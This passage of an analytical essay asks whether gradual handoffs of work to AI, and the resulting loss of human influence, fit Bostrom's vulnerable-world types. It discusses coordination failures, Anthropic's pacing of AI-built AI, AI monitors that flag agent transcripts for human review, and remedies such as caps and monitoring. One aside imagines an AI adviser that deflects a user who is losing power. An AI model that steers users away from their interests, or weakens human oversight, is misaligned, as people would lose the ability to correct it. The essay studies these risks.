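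Bales also answers Barnett's point about the interests of AI systems. Once such systems existed and had moral status, it might be just for them to have most of the influence, because they would outnumber humans. But that doesn't mean humans should want this outcome while they can still decide whether to create those systems. Barnett's comparison with children has the same limit. Parents owe independence to the children they have, but they have no obligation to have enough children to outvote the rest of their town. And if AI systems turn out to feel nothing, they can't benefit from having influence.

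### What follows for one handoff

If Barnett is right and people end up rich, safe and outnumbered, the ministry's benefits system contributes to an outcome that isn't bad. The system may make society depend slightly less on human cooperation, but that does no more damage than a new factory did in 1800 by making society depend slightly less on landowners. Handing the work to AI could still harm others in ordinary ways, such as officials losing their pay. Bostrom's category would apply only if those harms added up to devastation by themselves.

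If handoffs to AI lead to absolute disempowerment, the ministry's decision to delegate contributes to a real disaster. The decision may still do no harm on balance, because its marginal effect depends on what other decision makers do and on how close society is to a threshold.

On the existential version, even a tiny risk can dominate the calculation. Suppose the ministry's handoff raises the chance of catastrophe by one in a billion, so that ten million similar handoffs would raise it by about 1 per cent. If the catastrophe halves a world output of 100 trillion dollars a year for ten years, the expected loss is 500,000 dollars, well below the 5 million a year that applicants might gain from fewer wrong decisions. If the same annual loss lasts a million years and future losses count in full, the expected loss is 50 billion dollars, and the handoff looks far more harmful than beneficial. But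 a handoff that lowered the chance by one in a billion would then be worth 50 billion dollars, and nobody can measure such small changes or even be sure of their direction.

Someone who values self-government for its own sake may see a loss much sooner. Suppose the country has 10 million adults, and each would give up a dollar a year to have humans decide who gets disability benefit, even if humans make more mistakes. Handing those decisions to AI then takes away something worth 10 million dollars a year to them, twice what applicants gain from fewer errors. Unless quicker answers make up the difference, the handoff does slight harm to others overall from its first day, even if humanity never loses control of anything else. If each adult would give up only 20 cents, the loss would be 2 million dollars, and the handoff would still benefit others overall.

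## Failure to coordinate or shared miscalculation

Even if the loss of human influence would be as bad as Kulveit and his co-authors fear, people might bring it about, either because they foresaw it but could not stop one another or because they did not foresee it. The difference matters for Bostrom's typology because he attributes Type-2b vulnerabilities to incentives that act on people who cannot coordinate, and Type-0 vulnerabilities to bad luck.

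### Bostrom's test for bad luck

Bostrom calls the devastation in a Type-0 vulnerability "inadvertent", but a lack of intent is not enough to define the type, because drivers do not intend to damage the climate either. He therefore asks what the key actors would have done if they had been adequately coordinated. The disaster was bad luck, and the case is Type-0, if they would still have gone ahead because they wrongly believed that the benefits outweighed the harms. If they would have held back together, the disaster was a coordination failure.

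His illustrations come from physics. In 1942 Edward Teller, a scientist on the American project to build an atomic bomb, realised that a nuclear explosion might start a self-sustaining reaction in the surrounding air or water. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the Los Alamos laboratory, ordered calculations, which indicated that this would not happen. The first test explosion, in 1945, confirmed the result. In 1954 American scientists miscalculated the yield of a thermonuclear test called Castle Bravo. They expected 6 megatons, or 8 at most, because they assumed that only one of the two lithium isotopes in the bomb would contribute. The other contributed even more, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons.

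"Castle Bravissimo" is Bostrom's name for a hypothetical history in which a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere and the scientists overlooked this as easily as they overlooked the second isotope. All life on land would have ended by accident in 1945. Bostrom points out that the disaster might not have been pure bad luck. Careful calculations might have left a 1 per cent chance of ignition, with another ten years needed to settle the question. The project's leaders would presumably have wanted everyone to wait, but they might have gone ahead for fear that Germany would get the bomb first. Rivalry would then have caused the disaster, making it a Type-2a case in which the devastating harm is only probable.

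He therefore offers a clearer example, "surprising strangelets", in which a physics experiment turns the planet into strange matter. Physicists have analysed this possibility and put the chance at practically zero, but their analysis could contain a hidden flaw, as the Castle Bravo calculation did. No enemy is racing to finish the experiment first, so the world's laboratories would presumably still have run it if they had all decided together.

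### What the makers know

The same test applies to the earlier example of 100 makers, in which each maker gains 1 from a handoff but the 60th handoff harms society by 1,000.

If every maker knows these figures, a coordinated group stops at 59. Separate makers may well go on to 100, since no single maker can then prevent the loss. This is a Type-2b vulnerability, at least if contributing to the loss counts as slightly damaging. The firms in *The AI Layoff Trap* are in much the same position. They foresee the lost sales perfectly and still automate too much.

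If nobody knows about the threshold, a coordinated group expects to gain 100 and makes every handoff. A world government would make the same mistake as separate firms, so the case is closer to Type-0. A group that is only partly ignorant can make this mistake too. Going from 59 handoffs to 100 gains another 41 and risks losing 1,000, which seems worthwhile if the group thinks the chance of the loss is below 4.1 per cent. A group that estimated the chance at 2 per cent would go ahead in good faith, even if the loss was in fact certain.

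Now suppose 70 of the makers put the chance at 1 per cent and the other 30, who have read the same research, put it at 20 per cent. If they vote, the majority chooses all 100 handoffs. If they average their estimates, they get 6.7 per cent and stop at 59. Bostrom's test gives no definite answer because he doesn't specify how adequately coordinated people settle a disagreement. Without coordination, the 70 cross the threshold by themselves. None of the other 30 can then prevent the loss by holding back, and each would give up a gain of 1 by doing so, so they may join in too. If the loss comes, the 70 will have miscalculated, while the 30 will have been caught in a coordination failure.

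Handoffs to AI seem closest to this mixed case. Kulveit and his co-authors have published their warning, so at least some people now foresee the danger. Barnett knows the argument but still expects people to live well, and many managers have never heard of it. A treaty among AI makers would solve only part of the problem, because those who see no danger have little reason to sign.

### A risk that builds up

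Type-0 is an awkward fit even when nobody foresees the loss. Bostrom defines it by "some technology" with a hidden risk, where discovering the technology leads to devastation. For example, a particle accelerator might destroy the planet the first time somebody switched it on. The pump manufacturer's ordering system would not cause devastation by itself, and becomes part of a danger only because millions of other makers also hand off work. Nobody discovers a society run mostly by AI or decides to switch it on, so it fits the definition poorly too, although it could count as a "technology" because Bostrom includes institutional designs.

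A slow process also gives people time to find out that they are wrong. If they have a 10 per cent chance each year of noticing where handoffs are leading, the chance that they miss it for 20 years running is only about 12 per cent. For the mistake to last that long, something has to keep misleading them. Perhaps everyone watches the same wrong measure, in which case another year of watching adds little. Or the harm may stay hidden until it is too late to reverse, as with skills that nobody practises any more. So a shared miscalculation about handoffs has to be more persistent than the one at Castle Bravo, where the scientists could not correct their error once the explosion had begun.

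### Whether good advice would be enough

AI systems might give people the foresight to avoid losing power. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, raised this objection in an online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*. He supposed that developers had learned to make each AI system reliably do what the person in charge of it wants, at little extra cost. People could then ask their systems where a proposed way of running things would lead, and they would choose something else if the answer was that humans would lose all their power. He thought even selfish people would ask, because shareholders, board members and officials want to keep the power they have. Greenblatt did worry that some people would use AI to take power from others, but humans would then still hold it.

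He also allowed, in passing, that problems which require coordination might not go so well. The paper concentrated on these problems. One co-author accepted that such well-behaved systems might be enough, but thought it depended on how hard it is to coordinate. People may be fine if coordinating is easy, but if it is very hard, they might see the trap clearly and still walk into it.

The same author imagined several small states in an arms race, each with an AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate a way out. But they might also devise new ways to commit to threats, and the less sophisticated ones might reject a complicated agreement for fear of losing power later. The author was unsure whether collective action gets easier or harder when everyone becomes smarter together, and regarded this as the main factual question in the dispute.

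Other participants doubted that good advice would reach the decisions that matter. If half the officials in charge of AI oversight let their AI systems negotiate a treaty but the other half thought the idea stupid, the race would continue. Firms and governments, which own most AI systems, may also have different goals from their employees. One author imagined an adviser that politely confirms that the user is losing power, explains that it can't legally help to change the government, and offers mental health tips instead.

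Another objection was that if AI systems can settle in seconds what takes a human committee a week, a firm that waits for the committee will lose. Greenblatt replied that people don't need to approve each decision to stay in control, and that an AI system could run the whole company as long as humans still decided how to spend the profits.

He thought that part of the disagreement was about whether keeping humans in control is a one-time cost or a permanent one. Suppose two groups start with equal wealth, and one of them, the careful group, pays 10 per cent of its wealth once to keep its humans in charge. If both then grow at the same rate, the careful group still owns 47 per cent of their combined wealth after 50 years. But if the careless group doubles its wealth every year while care limits the other's growth to 90 per cent a year, the careful group owns only about 7 per cent after the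 same period.

Greenblatt makes a strong argument against the idea that everyone would become disempowered without noticing. If the advisers are good, the Type-0 version of the story becomes much less likely. But they would help the 30 worried makers in the example less, because those makers already knew the danger and couldn't stop the other 70.

### Resistance and correction

Besides holding back, people who see a danger can strike, sue, vote for another party or persuade a parliament to ban something. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences complains that the scenarios of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and his co-authors leave this out. Both describe positive feedback, in which each change reinforces the risk, but no negative feedback that would slow it down. As a result, society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, which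 he finds implausible given how people have treated earlier technologies. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's metaphor that technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it.

Moderate resistance can stop a process that would otherwise continue. In the earlier model, each handoff leads to an average of *r* others, and with an *r* of 1.1 the process doesn't stop by itself. If opponents prevent an average of 0.3 further handoffs per handoff, *r* falls to 0.8, and each initial handoff leads to an average total of only five, including itself.

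However, *Why do we need social singularity?* also gives a reason why expectations might make things worse. Jedlička describes a bank that fails because its customers expect it to and withdraw their money. He thinks that expecting very advanced AI could likewise cause a social upheaval before the AI arrives, which he calls a *social singularity*. Managers who expect AI to sweep through their industry may hurry to adopt it, so a frightening forecast will not necessarily slow people down.

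Kulveit and his co-authors consider an attempt to protect people's economic power through the state and public attitudes, but they expect firms to use their growing wealth to turn both against it. So the disagreement is mostly about how strong the opposition would be. This matters a great deal to whether the world is vulnerable in Bostrom's sense, because strikes, lawsuits and elections already exist in the semi-anarchic default condition. If they would usually stop the process in time, devastation is not extremely likely by default, and the world does not meet his definition.

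### Companies that hand AI research to AI

AI companies are a case in which the makers have said publicly what they foresee. In September 2026, Anthropic published figures on how much of its own research and development its model Claude does. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of this work, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Leads" means that Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises. Claude at least "collaborates" on more than 90 per cent of the work, which means doing large parts of it under close direction, but it did not work fully autonomously in any area that the company measured.

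Anthropic used Claude to produce these ratings. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that the company drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records, had Claude investigate how staff and AI carried them out, and had separate copies of Claude grade the level of automation. The exact percentage should therefore be treated with some caution, but if the grading stayed the same, the rise from below 1% to 26% is hard to explain by lenient grading alone.

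Anthropic has also handed much of the supervision to AI. Raj writes that AI monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of its research agents a week for further review, and that humans see about 50 of the most urgent. This may be a sensible use of people's time, but it means Anthropic partly relies on AI to notice mistakes that AI might be making.

Earlier that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing the risks can keep up. He also warned that commercial incentives could produce a race to the bottom. Anthropic had explained in June that it would not simply stop on its own because, as The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* summarizes it, a pause by one company would only change who leads. This is very close to Bostrom's view that a single careful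 actor can do almost nothing about a Type-2b vulnerability.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes how the four biggest AI companies, though rivals, endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on a single Saturday. Carrying it out requires much more than an endorsement. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports that Amodei thinks governments may have to exempt the companies from some antitrust rules so that they can cooperate on safety, and that any agreement with authoritarian states would have to deal with secret cheating.

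On 30 November Amodei published a second essay, with a more precise proposal. Companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to help improve its successors. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* explains that he wanted this in law because one company that refused to comply could endanger the public. In the meantime, Anthropic would wait 14 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* adds that the company had postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, and might later lengthen the 14-day wait.

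The difference between 14 days and 60 to 90 roughly indicates how much less a maker will do alone than it wants everyone to do. This is roughly what one would expect from a coordination failure that the makers foresee. A company also loses something real by waiting. The Straits Times reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI.

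Even a general agreement to slow down does not settle what to limit. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that a few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, two leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, separately proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become. It also reports that Anthropic continued its smaller research projects during the delay, which would make up for part of the lost time.

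Some critics think these steps hardly count as slowing down. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares the companies to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who should stop but has only eased off slightly. He supposes that six more generations of Claude may follow once AI can build its own successors. Six waits of 14 days would add at most 84 days, and six waits of 60 to 90 days would add at most 360 to 540. The actual delays could be shorter because researchers could keep using the previous model while they waited.

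In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined it, a question close to Bostrom's test. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then develop the most powerful AI first, which is a coordination problem. But he also believes that AI will bring enormous benefits and that companies can build it safely, so thezvi presumes that his answer would be no.

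If that presumption is right, a disaster could be either a coordination failure or a shared miscalculation. The companies are moving faster than at least some of them say they would like, and a disaster caused by that speed would be a coordination failure. But they might build the technology even if they could all agree to stop. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the size of the risks depends on the choices of developers and societies. If he is wrong, and no available choice would have made the risks acceptable, then a disaster at the slower pace some companies say they would like would be a shared miscalculation, and a treaty setting that pace would not have prevented it.

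The comparison with other handoffs has limits. Amodei worries mainly about losing control of AI systems, misuse and economic disruption, which are not quite the slow loss of influence that Kulveit and his co-authors describe. The case also involves a few powerful companies instead of the "great many actors" in the Type-2b definition, which makes it closer to Type-2a in that respect. But having so few companies ought to make coordination easier. Their heads know one another, follow the same research and have publicly accepted that the danger exists. The warning did lead to some correction within three months, as Jedlička would expect. Thousands of purchasing departments and benefits offices would have to coordinate without knowing who the others are, and mostly without having heard that there is anything to agree on.

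## Whether a new category is needed

Bostrom presents his typology as a way of noticing important considerations, then asks which remedies suit which type. A new category for handoffs is therefore justified if people relying on the existing four types would overlook a real danger or respond to it badly, but not if it only describes handoffs more tidily.

### Four options

The simplest option is to keep the definition and take "slightly damaging" to mean that an act contributes slightly to a cumulative problem. This reading covers all of Bostrom's examples and requires no corrections to existing writing about Type-2b. But people who read the definition without this explanation will look for damage. An official checking whether the ministry's benefits system was part of a Type-2b vulnerability would look for people it harmed, find that applicants had gained overall, and rule it out.

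Another option is to delete the words "slightly damaging", so that only the combined effect has to be harmful. The definition would then cover 100 handoffs that take society past a threshold, even though no one person making a handoff could have prevented the loss. But it would be far too broad, because it would also cover acts that contribute nothing to the harm. If all the world's handoffs together devastate civilization, then so do all the handoffs plus all the world's birthday parties, and the definition would cover the parties too.

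The missing condition is that each act adds to the problem. A Type-2b vulnerability would then exist if, at some level of technology, a great many actors have reason to do something that adds slightly to a cumulative problem, and their actions together devastate civilization unless the world has left the semi-anarchic default condition. This definition has the same scope as the contribution reading but doesn't depend on an unusual sense of "damaging". The drawback is that there would be two versions of a definition people already cite. Applying it would also still require identifying what is accumulating, which is harder for handoffs to AI than for carbon dioxide.

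One could also divide Type-2b into cases where each act does net harm and cases where it doesn't. The division would matter politically, because a government can defend a ban more easily when each act makes the public worse off. But an act can move from one group to the other without itself changing. In the earlier example of 100 firms with rising costs, the first handoff did good when it happened but net harm once all 100 were in place. Nobody could classify a handoff without knowing how many others there would be.

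Most remedies also shouldn't depend on whether an act does net harm. If a commuter's exhaust costs other people four dollars, economists would usually recommend a charge of four dollars, whether the drive is worth three dollars to the commuter or ten. The commuter would then drive only if the trip were worth more than the charge.

The most ambitious option is to add a new type of vulnerability, the gradual loss of the capacity to correct course. A civilization would have this vulnerability if ordinary incentives led people to gradually give up their ability to notice that things were going wrong and to change them. This loss is probably what worries people most about the benefits office, where the decisions are less dangerous than the lack of anyone who could reverse them.

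Bostrom's account of how vulnerabilities open and close gives this option some support. In his "easy nukes" story, the dangerous period ends when people can afford to stop explosions from doing unacceptable damage, or when they lose the technology to cause them. If neither ever happens, the world is permanently vulnerable. A civilization that has lost the capacity to correct course would be permanently vulnerable for a different reason, since nobody could apply a remedy even if one existed.

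Bostrom's types distinguish ways in which devastation comes about, such as easy destruction, bad incentives or bad luck. Losing the capacity to correct course does not fit among them. A country that could no longer change direction might be destroyed by easily made nuclear weapons, a rival's first strike or a hotter climate, or it might carry on comfortably for centuries.

### White balls that pile up

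Other researchers' frameworks for slow or cumulative disasters might supply a better new type. *The Fragile World Hypothesis* (Manheim, 2020) adds a fifth possibility to Bostrom's four. Manheim argues that even if the urn holds no black ball, the white and gray ones could accumulate until civilization is too fragile to survive a shock. He hypothesizes that if technology develops indefinitely, a shock big enough to cause complete collapse eventually becomes almost certain.

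He starts from a simple model in which a system fails if any of its parts fails. If each of *N* parts has an independent chance *F* of failing in a year, the system's chance of failing is 1 − (1 − *F*)^*N*. A family farm once needed a family, a blacksmith and draft animals. If each of these three inputs has a 1 per cent chance of failing, the farm has about a 3 per cent chance of failing. A modern farm depends on satellites, specialised chips, remote servers and much else. With 50 inputs at 1 per cent each, its chance of failing is nearly 40 per cent, and halving the risk of every input only reduces this to 22 per cent.

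A farmer may still be right to add each input. If each one raises the harvest by 2 per cent, 50 of them raise the average harvest by about 63 per cent, even counting the years when the farm fails. A farmer with savings could get through those years. But if all the farms in a country rely on the same satellites, they fail in the same year, and people go short of food that year even though the average harvest is higher.

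Manheim thinks collapse requires three further conditions. People must be unable to go back to simpler systems, perhaps because they have scrapped the old equipment and the workers who understood it have left. Failures must be rare enough that people build far more complicated systems before discovering the danger. Finally, failures must spread from one system to another or strike many at once. This happened to carmakers in 2011, when a tsunami in Japan shut the one factory that made pigments for all their suppliers of metallic paint.

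The argument about white balls works even if no single step is harmful. However, each ball stands for a technology, not an act, and Manheim relies on an external cost to explain why firms make their systems too fragile. A firm can lose only what it has, but its failure may also hurt others. Suppose a failure would cost the firm 10 million dollars and everybody else 90 million. A safeguard that lowers the chance of failure by one percentage point is worth 100,000 dollars to the firm and a million to society. If the safeguard costs 300,000 dollars, the firm won't buy it.

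Manheim compares this underinvestment to climate change in Bostrom's paper and says his hypothesis could be an example of a vulnerable world. So the hypothesis is new at the level of technologies, but at the level of acts much of it looks like Type-2b. The outcome he describes also differs from gradual disempowerment, because a fully automated economy might be extremely robust, with spare copies of everything, and still leave people without influence.

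### Vulnerability, exposure and erosion

Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, object to the habit of looking for one event that could end humanity. They treat existential risk as the product of three factors:

- Hazard: the external source of peril.
- Vulnerability: a weakness in human systems that makes people more likely to succumb.
- Exposure: the number, scope and nature of the points where hazard and vulnerability meet.

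Because the factors multiply, halving people's vulnerability reduces the risk as much as halving the hazard. Liu and colleagues also sort vulnerabilities and exposures by origin. Ontological ones come from human nature or our place in the universe. Passive ones arise because people did nothing, active ones because people did too little or the wrong thing, and intentional ones because people created them on purpose.

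Handoffs could fall into several of these groups. A ministry that forgets to keep its officials in practice creates a passive vulnerability. A ministry that installs a system with no way to overrule it creates an active vulnerability, and a government that replaces its guards because they might refuse an order creates one intentionally. None of these steps has to hurt anyone when it happens, since a vulnerability may do no damage until a hazard arrives. The scheme is therefore useful for describing what is wrong with a handoff that everybody likes. It fits less well if the loss of human influence is itself the disaster, because then no separate hazard is needed.

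*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) comes closest to Bostrom's original wording. It contrasts *decisive* risks, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligence, with *accumulative* ones. On Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions weaken society's resilience until an event triggers an irreversible collapse. She compares these disruptions to greenhouse gas emissions, each of which seems minor.

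Her main scenario is set in 2040. Deepfakes have ruined public debate, criminals break into household devices, surveillance is everywhere, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. A cyberattack then cuts power on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out among people who no longer trust any news source, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

Kasirzadeh describes the steps as disruptions and adverse events, so her hypothesis requires them to be harmful, though only slightly compared with the end result. Type-2b already covers much of her scenario. Parts of it are closer to Type-1, since whoever attacks the power grids is presumably not doing so just to save money. Her framework therefore adds a good deal about how harms interact, but it has no category for useful handoffs. *Gradual Disempowerment* also needs no final shock. *Why do we need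 social singularity?* puts the two accounts in one class because both are gradual, which hides their difference over whether the steps are harmful.

Andrew Critch, who wrote the 2021 scenario about management software that spreads through an industry, offers a different concept, the *robust agent-agnostic process*, which continues in much the same way whichever people, firms or machines perform it. If a cautious chief executive refuses the software, a competitor adopts it, and if the board replaces that chief executive, the refusal ends. The concept depends on how easily others can replace an actor, so it applies equally to harmful, harmless and useful steps.

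Critch's idea is a reason not to look for a culprit or rely on one well-behaved AI system when making a diagnosis. But Bostrom's remark about the lone careful actor already makes much the same point about Type-2b. An arms race between two states, which would be Type-2a, can also continue after both have changed their leaders. So several types can share the property Critch describes.

### Charges and caps

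A new type would still be worthwhile if handoffs needed different remedies from other Type-2b cases. The obvious remedy for acts that each do slight harm is a charge equal to that harm, like the tax on automated tasks in *The AI Layoff Trap*. Whether this works depends on how the harm grows.

Suppose 100 makers would each gain from a handoff. The smallest gain is 1,000 dollars a year, the next is 2,000, and so on up to 100,000. Each handoff costs other people 40,000 dollars a year. If the government charges that amount per handoff, only the 60 makers that gain more than this go ahead, and each of their handoffs does more good than harm. The government could get the same result with a cap, by selling 60 permits to the highest bidders.

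Now suppose the government has underestimated the gains, and each maker gains 10,000 dollars more than it assumed. Ten more makers go ahead under the charge, and they are right to, since their gains exceed the harm. The cap would stop them, and the world would miss out on 55,000 dollars a year in net gains.

The same mistake is far more serious if handoffs cost other people nothing until the 61st, which costs them 10 million dollars a year. The charge then lets 70 makers go ahead, which crosses the threshold, while the cap limits the number to 60. The table gives the net result for everyone in thousands of dollars a year, excluding payments to the government, which only move money around.

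| | Charge of 40 per handoff | Cap of 60 handoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Each handoff costs others 40 | 2,485 | 2,430 |
| The 61st handoff costs others 10,000 | −4,715 | 4,830 |

The economist Martin Weitzman worked out when each method is better in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974). In terms of handoffs, let *b* be the amount by which the gain from one more handoff falls as their number rises by one, and *d* the amount by which the harm rises. If σ² is the average squared error in the government's estimate of the gains, the advantage of a charge over a cap is roughly

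σ²(*b* − *d*)/(2*b*²)

If each handoff does the same harm, *d* is 0. In the example, *b* is 1 and the error is 10, so the formula gives an advantage of 50, close to the 55 in the table. If each handoff did 3 more harm than the last, *d* would be 3 and the advantage would be −100, so the cap would be better. A threshold is an extreme case of steeply rising harm, but the formula assumes smooth curves, so it does not strictly apply to a sudden jump.

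Thresholds also cause a more basic problem for charges. Economists usually set the charge equal to the harm that one act does, given what everybody else does. In the earlier threshold example, that harm was zero for each maker once all 100 had gone ahead, so the charge would be zero under the usual rule. A charge per act therefore depends on the assumption that each act does harm, while a cap requires only that the acts do harm in total.

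To set a cap, somebody has to know roughly where the threshold is and count the right thing. This may be possible in narrow cases. In the earlier example of the 1,000 guards, a law that allowed at most 599 machines would preserve the human guards' power to refuse, and a sensible legislature would choose a lower number to be safe. A cap on handoffs in general would be much harder to write because there is no common unit for counting them.

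### When nobody knows the cost

Neither method works if the harm is hidden. A government can't charge for a loss nobody has noticed or set a cap at a threshold nobody suspects. If the loss is also irreversible, better information may come too late. People then need a way to notice the harm and enough human capacity to reverse the delegation.

Monitoring and reversibility are each of little use without the other. If people had a 50 per cent chance of noticing a problem in time and an independent 50 per cent chance of still being able to reverse it, they would avoid the loss one time in four. Perfect monitoring or perfect reversibility alone would raise this to one time in two.

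The benefits ministry could get some of both by having officials decide a random 2,000 of its 100,000 claims each year without AI. The officials would stay in practice, and the ministry could compare their decisions with the system's. Because officials make more mistakes than the system, this would cause about 100 extra wrong decisions a year. The ministry could reduce that number by running the same claims through the system afterwards and reviewing any disagreements. But a few applicants would still get worse service to guard against a danger that might never arise.

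Monitoring a whole society is harder. Kasirzadeh wants a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system. She thinks decisive risks call instead for central control, like that used to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. She considers the objection that nobody could track so many small disruptions, and replies that admitting the complexity makes better monitoring possible. But she accepts that researchers don't yet know which signals would give early warning that a threshold is near.

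In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković objects that Bostrom's remedies apply only once a dangerous technology has appeared. He proposes mapping possible technologies in advance, so that people can identify the dangerous ones and avoid developing them. Such a map would help least with handoffs, because an ordering system and a benefits system would each look beneficial. It would have to show which combinations of useful systems leave people unable to intervene. Ćirković concedes that critics could call such socially mediated dangers extremely difficult to model, but he points out that experts have wrongly declared many technical projects impossible.

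### Two sets of remedies

Bostrom's most drastic remedy, preventive policing, is mainly for Type-1 cases, where one person who slips through could destroy a city. He thinks most Type-2b cases don't need it. In "worse global warming", dangerous levels of gas take time to build up, so governments can hold polluters to account afterwards and tolerate a few who escape. Such cases still need effective global governance, because some states would otherwise leave the expensive emissions cuts to others.

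Global governance could matter just as much for handoffs. A country that insisted on human guards or officials might fall behind one that didn't, so a national cap would be under constant pressure. Accountability afterwards is less promising, because a ministry that improved its service has no obvious offence to answer for, whereas an investigator can measure what came out of a chimney. And if people have lost control of the courts and the legislature by then, they may not be able to hold anyone to account.

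Bostrom also recommends *differential technological development*, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. Manheim similarly thinks that investing in resilience would help with fragility, but policing would not. For handoffs, this might mean first funding tools that help officials check a decision, and then tools that replace officials. This remedy would be modest, but it wouldn't require anyone to prove that a particular replacement did harm.

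Kulveit and his co-authors are much less sure of what would work. They write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment, and that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough. The work they call for includes protecting human influence, estimating how far disempowerment has gone, and understanding how people, institutions and AI systems interact across a civilization. The last two are ways to find out what is happening, which seems right because the harms are mostly hidden.

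The two sets of remedies can also conflict. Bostrom imagines a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI classifies what people are doing and passes anything suspicious to human officers. He estimates that if this cost about 140 dollars per person a year, covering everyone would take less than 1 per cent of world GDP. He does not claim that it would be desirable overall, and he warns that such powers could help despots protect themselves from rebellion. This remedy for easy mass destruction would itself be an enormous handoff to AI, and it would weaken people's ability to resist the state.

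He even suggests that a society might drift into it without a great shock, because each small increase in data collection would be convenient. Liu and colleagues notice the same conflict in another case, where AI surveillance helps stop someone engineering a pandemic but also gives a totalitarian government accurate information about whom to repress. A regulator who had only Bostrom's four types in mind could easily count the first effect and miss the second.

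### One type with several remedies

Charges, caps and monitoring suit different patterns of harm, but that is weak evidence for a new category. Governments and scientists already use all three to address global warming, and they still treat it as one problem. Sweden taxes carbon dioxide, the European Union caps emissions from power stations and factories and lets firms trade permits, and scientists monitor ice sheets for irreversible changes.

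Bostrom's Type-2b also contains cases with different remedies. Governments could deal with "worse global warming" after the event, but they might need strong surveillance powers to stop the "runaway mob" before it grew. So a difference in remedy justifies a new type only if the existing one would lead people to the wrong response, and that depends mostly on how they read "slightly damaging". A government that looks for damage from each act will prefer a charge, set it at zero for the ministry's system and conclude that nothing more is needed. If it considers the acts' combined effect instead, it can consider all the remedies. Rewording the definition corrects the act-by-act reading without adding a fifth type.

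The loss of the capacity to correct course is the strongest remaining candidate for a new category, because it can take away the remedies. But if that loss is bad enough to count as devastation, handoffs that contribute to it belong in the reworded Type-2b, except those that well-coordinated makers would have chosen anyway, which are closer to Type-0. If it isn't bad enough, something else has to go wrong for devastation to occur, and one of the existing types probably describes that.

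In the second case, it would be more useful to record the loss alongside the type, as engineers might note both what could start a fire in a building and whether the exits are locked. One could then ask how long people would be able to notice and reverse each vulnerability. This would also help with Type-1 and Type-2a, since a state that has handed its police or missiles to AI may find it harder to stand down.
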